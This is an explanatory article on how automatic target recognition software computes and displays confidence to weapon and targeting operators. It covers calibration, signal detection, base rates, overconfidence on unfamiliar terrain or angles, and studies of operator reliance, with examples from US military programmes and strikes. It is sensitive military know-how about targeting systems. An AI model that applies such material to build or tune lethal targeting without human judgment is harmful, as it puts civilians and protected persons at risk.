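# Showing weapon and targeting operators how confident a machine is

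## What target recognition software tells its operator

Automatic target recognition software searches the output of a sensor, such as a radar, a thermal camera or a satellite, for objects of military interest and labels each one it finds. Engineers tend to call it aided target recognition when a person makes the final decision. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) traces the field to the detection of enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. For decades, engineers designed the filters and templates by hand. Newer systems mostly use neural networks, which learn to recognize a tank or an airliner from many labeled pictures.

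Targeting software is widely used. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the US military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence data and speeds up targeting, has over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Small units are further behind. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes Army drones that search an area by themselves and send their detections to a squad's handheld map, a technique the Army had not yet fielded at the time.

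Target recognition software makes mistakes, and in some conditions it makes many. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight families of detectors on footage of people, cars and armored vehicles in France and Norway. The best scored close to 30% average precision. A perfect detector would score 100% on this measure, which is not the share of objects found. Those detectors had trained only on civilian pictures, so the score is a poor guide to how a purpose-built system would perform. Chern and colleagues trained a detector on the kind of object it had to find. In a test, it found 92% of the aircraft, and 96% of its detections were correct.

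An operator needs to know when to believe the software. The display can show a score, a graded alert, a figure for the software's past record or a special map symbol. Each of these should lead to appropriate reliance, meaning the operator follows the software when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

### From radar echo to white box

In early 1995 the US Air Force parked a Scud-B launcher, a Soviet missile truck 43 feet long, at three sites in Florida and flew an F-15 with an improved radar past it. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a later test in which twelve volunteers viewed the radar images with and without help from detection software.

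At a resolution of four feet, the launcher is a streak about ten pixels long. A detector scores each pixel by how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. The user sets a threshold, and a clustering routine groups the pixels that score above it into regions of interest. A classifier would normally then label each region, but the experiment went without one for lack of pictures to train it on. The software found from 0 to 51 regions in a picture. See and colleagues drew identical white boxes around only the four highest-scoring regions, because earlier studies had shown that operators do not tolerate more than four false alarms.

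By this point most of what the detector computed is gone. The strongest of the four regions looks the same as the weakest, and the fifth isn't shown, even if it nearly tied with the fourth. Every picture got four boxes, including the one-third of pictures on which the software had missed all the vehicles.

Neural networks have changed the components of target recognition software more than the order of its steps. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the popular detector Faster R-CNN first proposes between a thousand and a million boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain any object, then drops the low scorers and classifies the rest. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) gives the same order for radar images, detection and then classification. If the detector misses an object, the classifier never receives it. The software in *An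 Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) looks for unexploded bombs on runways, and its detector had trouble with one small type of bomblet, possibly because the bomblet was sometimes close to the runway in color.

Each object that remains gets a label and a confidence score, such as 0.9 for "tank". Another threshold then determines which objects appear on the screen. Chern and colleagues' system marks each object above that threshold with a green box on a map. The user can lower the threshold to miss fewer objects or raise it to get fewer false detections. The default is the threshold that had the best F1 score in testing, and F1 counts a missed object and a false detection as equally bad. At that setting, the system found 90% of the gas wells in a test across four regions, and about one green box in six marked something else. Equal weights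 may be reasonable for gas wells, but probably not for any weapon.

The threshold also turns a score into a yes-or-no alert. If it is 0.5, objects scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both get a box, and an object scoring 0.49 gets nothing. Gabriella Larkin and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory describe how this may affect soldiers looking through a sight, in a 2020 article in the journal of DSIAC, a Defense Department information center. If a man's rifle keeps disappearing behind brush, his score may cross the threshold repeatedly, so that his highlight flickers between "threat" and "nonthreat". Soldiers may also pay equal attention to a near-certain threat and a doubtful one because the highlights look alike.

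The plain alert still has some merit. It is quick to read, and since the operator must either fire or not, someone has to set a threshold, which in a binary alert is set before the operator looks.

### Four things a display may show

A number or symbol on a targeting display can stand for several different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

A confidence score applies to a single output. The satellite company Planet gives its customers a score from 0.3 to 1 with each detection, and Planet's *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* explains it as the likelihood that the detection is true. If the scores are well calibrated, nine in ten detections scored 0.9 will be true, but calibration varies from system to system. Even when scores are well calibrated, the operator may have information that the software lacks. *Context Exploitation using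 Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York, and hardly anyone would find the two reports equally credible.

Reliability is how often the software has been right over many cases, such as 74% of the time. The figure is the same for every object on the screen, so it can't help the operator choose between them.

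Uncertainty about position is separate from uncertainty about detection, because software can report a tank with high confidence and still give an inaccurate position. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, describes how a surveillance aircraft passes coordinates to a fighter-bomber. The coordinates may be old or inexact and the target may have moved, so the crew has to search an area with a sensor that covers 1.67 degrees. Crews compared it to "looking through a soda straw." John Graybeal and colleagues at an Army research center had soldiers search scenes with markers displaced by various angles from the real threat. The markers helped the search substantially, but displacement hurt performance.

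Another kind of uncertainty concerns identity, meaning what kind of object this is and whose it is. A high score does not resolve this uncertainty if the category is too broad. Liezenga and colleagues put battle tanks and family cars into a single class, "vehicle", so a gunner shown a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would still lack the most important information, which is whether the object is a tank or a car. The designs in *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* show uncertainty about identity on a tactical map, in one version with text labels and in another with dots that give more detail when the user hovers over them.

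### Hits, misses and where to draw the line

Signal detection theory is the standard way to score a detector, whether human or software. It sorts every case into one of four categories. The counts below come from *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), in which a simulated threat detector processed 50 sets of drone photographs, 15 of them with a threat.

| | Threat present | No threat |
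|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms |
| No alert | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, 13 out of 15, or 0.87. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that did so, 11 out of 35, or 0.31. (The share of alerts that were real is yet another quantity, the positive predictive value. Here it is 13 out of 24, and it depends on how common threats are.)

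The theory pictures the evidence in each case as a single number. Harmless cases produce a bell curve of such numbers, and real threats produce a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The detector gives an alert whenever the evidence lies to the right of some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

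d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 1.11 − (−0.48) = 1.59

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × [1.11 + (−0.48)] = −0.31

A d′ of zero would mean that the alerts had nothing to do with the threats. The negative c means that this detector gives alerts readily. (Du and colleagues designed it with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.25; the small difference comes from rounding to whole cases.)

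If the cut-off moves from c = −0.31 to c = +0.31 and nothing else changes, the detector produces about 10 hits and 5 false alarms. The operator gets 15 alerts instead of 24, and a larger share of them are real. The display will probably seem much better. But d′ is still 1.59, and the detector misses about three more threats. A manufacturer's claim to have cut false alarms therefore means little without the hit rate.

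The calculations need a countable number of harmless cases. Photographs in an experiment provide one, but nobody can count everything in a forest that isn't a tank. Turner explains that military testers of recognition software avoid this problem by plotting the hit rate against the number of false alarms. He adapted that method to people so that pilots and software could take the same test.

### Following, checking and trusting

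Researchers use "compliance" for how an operator responds when an alert system sounds and "reliance", in a narrow sense of the word, for how the operator responds when it is silent. Du and colleagues measured both in an experiment where 60 students had to keep a drone swarm on course and report threats in its photographs, but could see only one display at a time. They measured compliance as the share of alerts after which a student reported a threat without looking at the photographs, and reliance as the share of silences in which the student neither looked nor reported a threat.

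An operator's trust in alerts can differ from their trust that no alert means no target. After a string of false alarms, an operator may stop acting on alerts but still relax when there are none, while one who has been caught out by a miss may keep acting on alerts but stay watchful without them. Samuel Monfort and colleagues, who worked with the US Army's night vision laboratory, found that unreliable cues in an augmented-reality display had different harmful effects depending on the type of error.

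Whether it is a mistake to accept or reject the software's advice depends on whether the software was right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for these mistakes. Misuse is overreliance, which in targeting means accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

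Two tendencies might explain such behavior. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself, which can mean acting on a wrong alert or missing a target because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take advice from software, even when it has the better record, often after seeing it make a mistake.

The Scud experiment appears to show misuse. Participants found the launcher in 79% of pictures both with and without boxes. But when See and colleagues split up the pictures with boxes, the figure was 88% where boxes marked all three vehicles in the scene and 71% where every box was wrong. The wrong boxes may not fully explain the lower figure, because pictures that the software gets wrong may be harder for people too. On open ground, participants found the launcher every time, even with four wrong boxes on the screen. They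 did poorly among trees and scrub, where they most needed help.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could get hurt. Culley and Madhavan (2013) adopt this definition in *Trust in automation and automation designers*. Reliance in the broad sense is behavior, and a survey that asks only about trust can miss large differences in it. In Du and colleagues' study, one group of students using the weaker of two detectors rated their trust at 53 out of 100 and left 84% of its silences unchecked. Another group, who were given different statistics about the same detector, rated their trust at 59 but left only 38% unchecked.

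### What a better indicator could do, and how it could fail

The argument for showing confidence, which the software has already computed, is that it lets the operator judge each alert separately. Of the 24 alerts in the table, 13 were real. An operator with no time to look and no other information can accept them all and be wrong 11 times, or reject them all and miss 13 threats. Suppose the software had marked ten alerts as strong, nine of them real, and fourteen as weak, four of them real (an invented split). Accepting the strong alerts and rejecting the weak ones would leave five errors. An operator with a little more time could reduce the errors further by checking the weak ones.

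Showing a confidence number works only if operators use it and interpret it correctly. They may ignore it, especially under pressure. Larkin and colleagues argue that a percentage next to a highlight is one more thing to look at and remember, and they would rather show confidence through the highlight itself, for example by its brightness. Operators may also misread the number. Larkin and colleagues cite the cone on hurricane maps, which widens as the storm's path becomes less certain, but which many viewers think shows the storm growing.

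People may trust a confidence figure too much. "87%" looks like a measurement even when the evidence supports only "probably", and a display can make an operator more certain without showing any figure. In a study by See and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. At the site with the most clutter, the white boxes raised average confidence from 3.1 to 3.8, while the share of correct answers went from 63% to 62%.

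## Where a confidence score comes from and when it is wrong

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class it has learned. These numbers, which engineers call logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into scores between 0 and 1: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by the total. Here is an invented case with three classes:

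| | Raw output | e to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Bus | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The display would show "tank, 0.84". The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the calculation doesn't compare them with how often the network is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that softmax scores follow the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated. If all three raw outputs were doubled, the tank would score 0.98, even though the classes would still rank in the same order.

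Training tends to make the raw outputs too large. In training, a network minimizes a penalty that keeps shrinking as the score of the correct class approaches 1, so a network that already labels every training picture correctly can still lower its penalty by making its raw outputs larger. This can make the network overconfident, meaning that its scores are higher than its share of correct answers. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident.

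### Comparing scores with results

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that 90% of the outputs scored at 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a miscalibrated model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on many days, only 70% of which are rainy.

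To check calibration, testers run the software on pictures with known answers, sort the outputs into bins by score, and work out the share of correct outputs in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs:

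ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

For 100 invented detections:

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The error is 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.075 = 0.13. An operator who trusted the scores in the top bin would expect two or three mistakes in 50 detections but get ten.

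Scores with a low calibration error are not necessarily useful, though. This software was right 68 times out of 100. If it gave every detection a score of 0.68, its calibration error would be zero, but the operator couldn't use the scores to tell correct detections from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and therefore also uses measures that compare each score with whether that detection was correct.

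*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is no score to calibrate where the software has missed a tank. A blank area on the map therefore doesn't mean that the detector gave that area a low score. Detectors are also generally worse calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

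Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct detection. The usual test divides the area shared by the software's box and the true box by the total area the two cover, and requires at least 0.5. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this test works badly for people seen from a drone through an infrared camera. If a person fills 4 by 12 pixels and the software's box is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the overlap is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. Of the detections that failed the overlap test and had no other person to match, 83.8% passed a test based mainly on distance, and their boxes were visibly on the person. Training a detector to fit its scores to the overlap test made calibration worse. In the images where people stood out least from the background, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. A detector's calibration figure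 therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "correct" was used.

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and a program can ask them for a confidence score in several ways. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compares six of these methods on 500 target images, using GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy stayed between 0.89 and 0.93, but the quality of the confidence scores differed substantially. One method made the fewest confident mistakes, and a different one had the lowest calibration error.

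### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same number T before softmax. With T = 2, the tank's score falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers try different values of T on labeled pictures that the network did not train on, and keep the one that makes the scores fit the labels best. Temperature scaling never changes the top label, so it does not correct misidentifications. For a two-way choice, it also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) explains. A rule that sends the most doubtful tenth of detections to an analyst would therefore select the same detections as before.

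Recalibration can work very well on familiar data. Nizri and colleagues used a related method, isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. On Australian rain forecasts it cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 and left accuracy almost unchanged. But they drew their test days at random from the same weather records as their training days. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in new conditions, warns that temperature scaling and similar techniques assume that new data will resemble the old in this way. Even a change in how common real targets are can make the corrected scores inaccurate.

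Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs, which is called an ensemble. If the networks make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them, and disagreement between the networks shows which cases are hard. But the networks may make the same mistakes. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, combined 25 networks that identify vehicles in radar images. When the training data included 250 real images alongside simulated ones, a single network correctly identified 86% of the known vehicles and the ensemble 92%. When all the training images were simulated, the single network got 43% right and the ensemble 35%. Averaging did not correct a flaw that all 25 networks had learned from the same data.

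Conformal prediction gives the operator a list of possible labels instead of a single one. The user picks an acceptable error rate, say 10%. Engineers run the network on a fresh set of labeled pictures, note the score that each picture's true class received, and find the cut-off that about 90% of those scores reach (with a small correction for the number of pictures). For each new picture, the software lists every class that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.10, the invented picture above would be labeled "tank or truck". Harder pictures get longer lists. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a photograph of a traffic accident in fire-like light received both "Fire" and "TrafficCollision".

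This method does come with a proof that the lists will contain the true class at least 90% of the time, however bad the network is, although a bad network will need long lists. The only assumption, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), is that the labeled pictures and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of conditions. The 90% is an average, so the lists could contain the true class 99% of the time in open desert and far less often in woodland. No list can contain a vehicle that the network has never learned. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio applied such lists to radar target recognition in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, including tests with unknown vehicles.

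*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses different mathematics to reach a similar kind of answer. Its classifier can assign belief to "bomber or civilian airliner" as a pair and keep it there until more evidence arrives.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Doubt about a target can have two sources, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing detail in the data. The Scud launcher that showed up as a streak ten pixels long is an example. A closer pass might add pixels, but more training pictures would not. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), a study for the US Army, defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If a network has never trained on a certain vehicle, training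 pictures of that vehicle would help, but a sharper picture of the target may not.

A single score does not show whether the image is ambiguous or the training data was inadequate. Ten networks might all give a blurred shape 0.5 for "tank" because the image is ambiguous. Another ten might split over a clear shape, with five giving it 0.95 and five giving it 0.05, because their training data did not determine the answer. Both averages are 0.5, but in the second case an operator who recognizes the vehicle should probably ignore the software. Comparing the scores within an ensemble of networks can reveal this difference, at least when the networks don't all share the same gap in their training data.

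Some detectors also estimate how uncertain they are about an object's position. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tests such estimates in drone detection. The estimated uncertainty was larger when the detector located the drone poorly in color video, but in infrared video it was about the same whether the position was good or bad. The drone's size in the image did not explain this difference, and the cause is unknown.

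### Unfamiliar scenes, angles and objects

A well-known military example of misplaced confidence is an experimental US Air Force target recognition program, described in December 2021 in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile on a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

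These are spoken estimates from an official, and the second could mean either that the average score was 0.9 or that the program gave high scores in nine cases out of ten. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the account which change caused the problem.

Softmax helps explain how a score can stay high on unfamiliar data, because it depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Outputs of −6, −8 and −9 give the tank the same 0.844 as outputs of 4, 2 and 1, so a network that finds almost nothing tank-like in a picture can still score it as a tank, provided it finds even less of a truck or a bus. An ordinary classifier also has no score for "none of these", so it has to label a tractor as one of the three.

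More recent tests vary one condition at a time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. Their accuracy fell from 96.8% on the kinds of terrain they had trained on to 22.8% on new terrain, partly because they had learned the background. In a separate test on familiar terrain, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, and a network still named the right type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On new terrain, showing only the vehicle raised accuracy to 30.8%.

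Viewing angle mattered about as much. Networks trained at one viewing angle above the horizon were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle, 58% at 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya then tested a case closer to a military target library, which holds most vehicles at most angles but has gaps. At a 45-degree gap, networks trained on none of the vehicles at the test angle got 22% right. When the training images included 30 of the 40 types at that angle, accuracy on the ten missing types fell to 9%, and the networks labeled nearly nine in ten images of the missing types as one of the other 30. They seem to have learned to treat the angle itself as a sign that a vehicle was one of those 30. Since they got 69% of those 30 types right, a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

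Shaya calls these errors confident, but the tests recorded only labels, so the scores are unknown. The proposed remedy relies on the angle of each image, which the software has, rather than on scores. The software can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

Lehmann and colleagues measured the confidence scores of 16 networks on overhead images of land and buildings, not targets, with artificial cloud added. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under full cover. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clear images. Under full cover it ranged from 0.32 for the best network to 0.82 for the worst, nearly always because the scores were too high. Neither temperature scaling fitted on clear images nor ensembles of five networks could counteract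 this. A more elaborate statistical layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

They also found that the networks with the best calibration in clear weather were not reliably the best under cloud, so a clear-weather test is a poor way to choose between products. Networks trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident under cloud than those trained on ordinary photographs. The internal representations of the satellite-trained networks changed less when cloud covered the scene, which may be why their scores stayed high. Cloud may not always cause overconfidence, however. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) studies networks that combine optical images with radar. Several strong ones were overconfident under cloud, but the proposed network's scores stayed close to its accuracy.

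Decoys are a harder problem because their makers design them to look familiar. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) proposes a measure of uncertainty that separates many unknown objects from known ones, but states that the measure may fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known class, as a good decoy does. If a decoy matches a tank in everything the sensor can register, no calculation on that sensor's data will distinguish the two.

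An obvious alternative is for the software to flag any input that looks unlike its training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this idea at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Their networks had trained on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, with heavy noise added. The method flagged an image if its internal representation lay too far from those of the training images. It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, which is reassuring. On vehicles it was much less helpful:

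| Network and images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, simulated images without noise | 66% | 98% |
| Network A, real images at a familiar angle | 30% | 69% |
| Network A, real images from higher up | 88% | 26% |
| Network D, real images from higher up | 96% | 81% |

Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot stand in for a measure of accuracy. In the last two rows, which rest on only 114 images, the network with more flags was right three times as often. Among the real images at a familiar angle, however, network A got 76% of the unflagged ones right and 52% of the flagged ones. So a flag may help an operator decide which image to check first, even though the number of flags is a poor guide to whether the software works in a new place.

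Flynn and colleagues also trained their networks on a few extra vehicles labeled only "unknown". The ensemble trained partly on real images got better at separating known vehicles from new ones, but its overall accuracy, including unknown vehicles, was still only 74%. It classified many of the unknown vehicles as one of two known types.

### What a calibrated score leaves out

Even if a score of 0.95 for "military truck" is perfectly calibrated, in the right weather and at the right angle, it indicates only the type of object, not whether anyone may lawfully attack it. The law of war protects medical transport and soldiers who have surrendered, and a truck has the same outline whether or not there is a wounded soldier in the back.

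The score also leaves out who is nearby. Military Times reported in 2026 that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke with leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, because the risk to civilians would otherwise be too high.

A confidence score also doesn't show whether the other information about a target is up to date or whether anyone has read it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the US military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible for the strike on the school. A recognition program could have correctly identified the target as a building, with a well-calibrated score, and the note would still have gone unread. Some targeting experts hope for software that automatically checks target lists against public services such as Google Maps and sends any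 mismatch to a person for review.

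## Base rates and how often an alert means a real target

When targets are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles:

| | Launcher | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

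The operator gets 518 alerts, but only 19 of them mark a launcher, so the positive predictive value is about 4%. The negative predictive value is the share of vehicles without an alert that are not launchers, which is 9,481 of 9,482, or 99.99%.

Bayes's rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answers from percentages. Multiply the base rate (0.2% here) by the hit rate to get the share of all vehicles that are launchers with an alert. Then multiply the share of other vehicles by the false alarm rate to get the share that are false alerts. The two products together cover every alert, so the positive predictive value is the first product divided by their sum:

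PPV = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

= (0.002 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.002 × 0.95) + (0.998 × 0.05)] = 0.0019 ÷ 0.0518 = 0.037

The negative predictive value works the same way, with correct rejections on top and all silences underneath:

NPV = 0.998 × 0.95 ÷ [(0.998 × 0.95) + (0.002 × 0.05)] = 0.9999

Finding all 20 launchers instead of 19 would hardly help, since only 20 of the 519 alerts would be real, still about 4%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alerts and raise the positive predictive value to about 28%, but doing this without missing more launchers takes a better detector. If engineers only raised the old detector's threshold, it would find about 15 launchers instead of 19, assuming its scores for launchers and for other objects follow bell curves of equal width.

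Good intelligence can raise the share of correct alerts more than either. If a tip-off placed all 20 launchers among 200 vehicles, the original software would give 19 true alerts and 9 false ones, so 68% of its alerts would be correct.

### The same score in a different place

Confidence scores depend on the base rate too. Suppose testers calibrated a detector on data in which half the objects were targets. Of every 100 objects that scored 0.9, 90 were targets and 10 were not. Because the data had equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a target is nine times as likely as a non-target to score 0.9.

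Now an army uses the detector where one object in a hundred is a target. There are 99 non-targets for each target, so for every 9 targets that score 0.9, 99 non-targets will get the same score. The display still shows 0.9, but the chance that the object is a target is 9 in 108, or about 8%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of targets divided by the number of non-targets:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a target here ÷ odds of a target in the test data)

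The same rule lowers a score of 0.99 to 50% and a score of 0.999 to 91%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the highest one is still the best to check first.

All this assumes that targets and non-targets each get the same mix of scores in the field as they did in testing. Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy on new terrain, and adjusting for the base rate would not have fixed that.

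### Why the local base rate is often unknown

Software could make the correction automatically if somebody supplied the local base rate, but that rate is hard to know in war. Engineers choose the share of targets in a test set, and a hospital can look up how common a disease is. An enemy hides launchers, moves them and puts out decoys, so the share of targets can change overnight or from one valley to the next. It also depends on where the search area ends and whether the software counts sheds and boulders as objects. An army will seldom learn what the unflagged vehicles really were, because nobody has much reason to check them.

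The number of alerts can't reliably show how many launchers are present, because the estimate requires a more exact false alarm rate than anyone has in a new place. With a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, 518 alerts from 10,000 vehicles imply 20 launchers. If the false alarm rate in this terrain is really 4.8%, the same alerts imply about 42 launchers, and if it is 5.2%, they imply none.

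A rough range is more realistic than a single figure. If intelligence officers think that between 0.1% and 1% of the vehicles are launchers, the positive predictive value is between 2% and 16%. Displaying "4%" would be falsely precise, but an operator can still tell from the range that most alerts are false.

### Two misreadings and a partial remedy

Base-rate neglect means judging an alert by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare targets are. A related mistake is to confuse "95% of targets are flagged" with "95% of flags are targets". This kind of mistake is easy to spot in familiar cases, since nearly all missile launchers are trucks but very few trucks are missile launchers, and harder to spot with percentages. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that is right for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If one bag in a hundred contains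 a threat, 16% of the scanner's alarms are correct.

Testing can hide the difference between a detector's hit rate and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real targets). If half the test cases are targets, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate also has a positive predictive value of 95%. A buyer who saw only that test would have no reason to distinguish the two figures.

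*Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015), a research review, reports that people generally do poorly on word problems that require Bayes's rule. The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group, like the 19 launchers and 499 other vehicles above. The base rate is already in the counts, so the reader only has to divide 19 by 518.

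*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians worked on four diagnostic problems. They calculated the right predictive value in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* and found a smaller average gain, with people solving 4% of problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies.

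Even with counts, about three-quarters of people get the answer wrong, and the benefit seems to go mainly to those who are good with numbers. In a paper in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and colleagues blame the errors on "frequency phobia", a reluctance to work with the counts as given. Counts have a more basic limit in targeting. Somebody has to know the base rate to write them down, and in that case the software can do the division and show the operator the result.

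### Which figure to give the operator

In their drone-swarm experiment, Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing the same detectors to the 60 students. Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a weak detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a strong one (d′ of 3). A trial was worth up to 10 points for steering and 5 for detection. Switching between the steering display and the photographs took half a second. A threat appeared in 30% of trials, a rate the students had to work out for themselves.

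Each group of 20 students saw a different kind of figure, which stayed on the screen throughout. Before starting, every student had to calculate it correctly from an example. In the table, results for the weak detector come before the slash and results for the strong one after it. The correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that set off no alert.

| Kind of figure | Figures shown | Silences left unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
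|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92% / 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% / 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Students shown predictive values scored higher than those shown hit and correct rejection rates, by 1.04 points with the weak detector (about 0.8 standard deviations) and 0.84 points with the strong one (about 0.6). Students shown the overall success rate also outscored the hit and correct rejection group, by 0.65 and 0.77 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations with either detector. Du and colleagues give no standardized effect sizes, but the standard deviation figures here follow from their means and standard errors. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, is 0.18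 for the total score and 0.28 for silences left unchecked. For comparison, replacing the weak detector with the strong one added 1.4 points on average.

None of the three kinds of figure made the students reliably better at finding threats. Detection accuracy was 84% to 86% with the weak detector and 90% to 91% with the strong one. Students earned the extra points by steering, because those who knew that the detector was nearly always right when it gave no alert spent less time checking at those moments. The kind of figure had no reliable effect on trust, or on how often students reported a threat without looking. Students checked alerts more often than their scores justified, and some said the steering was boring. Checking so often would have been a good habit if the button had fired a weapon.

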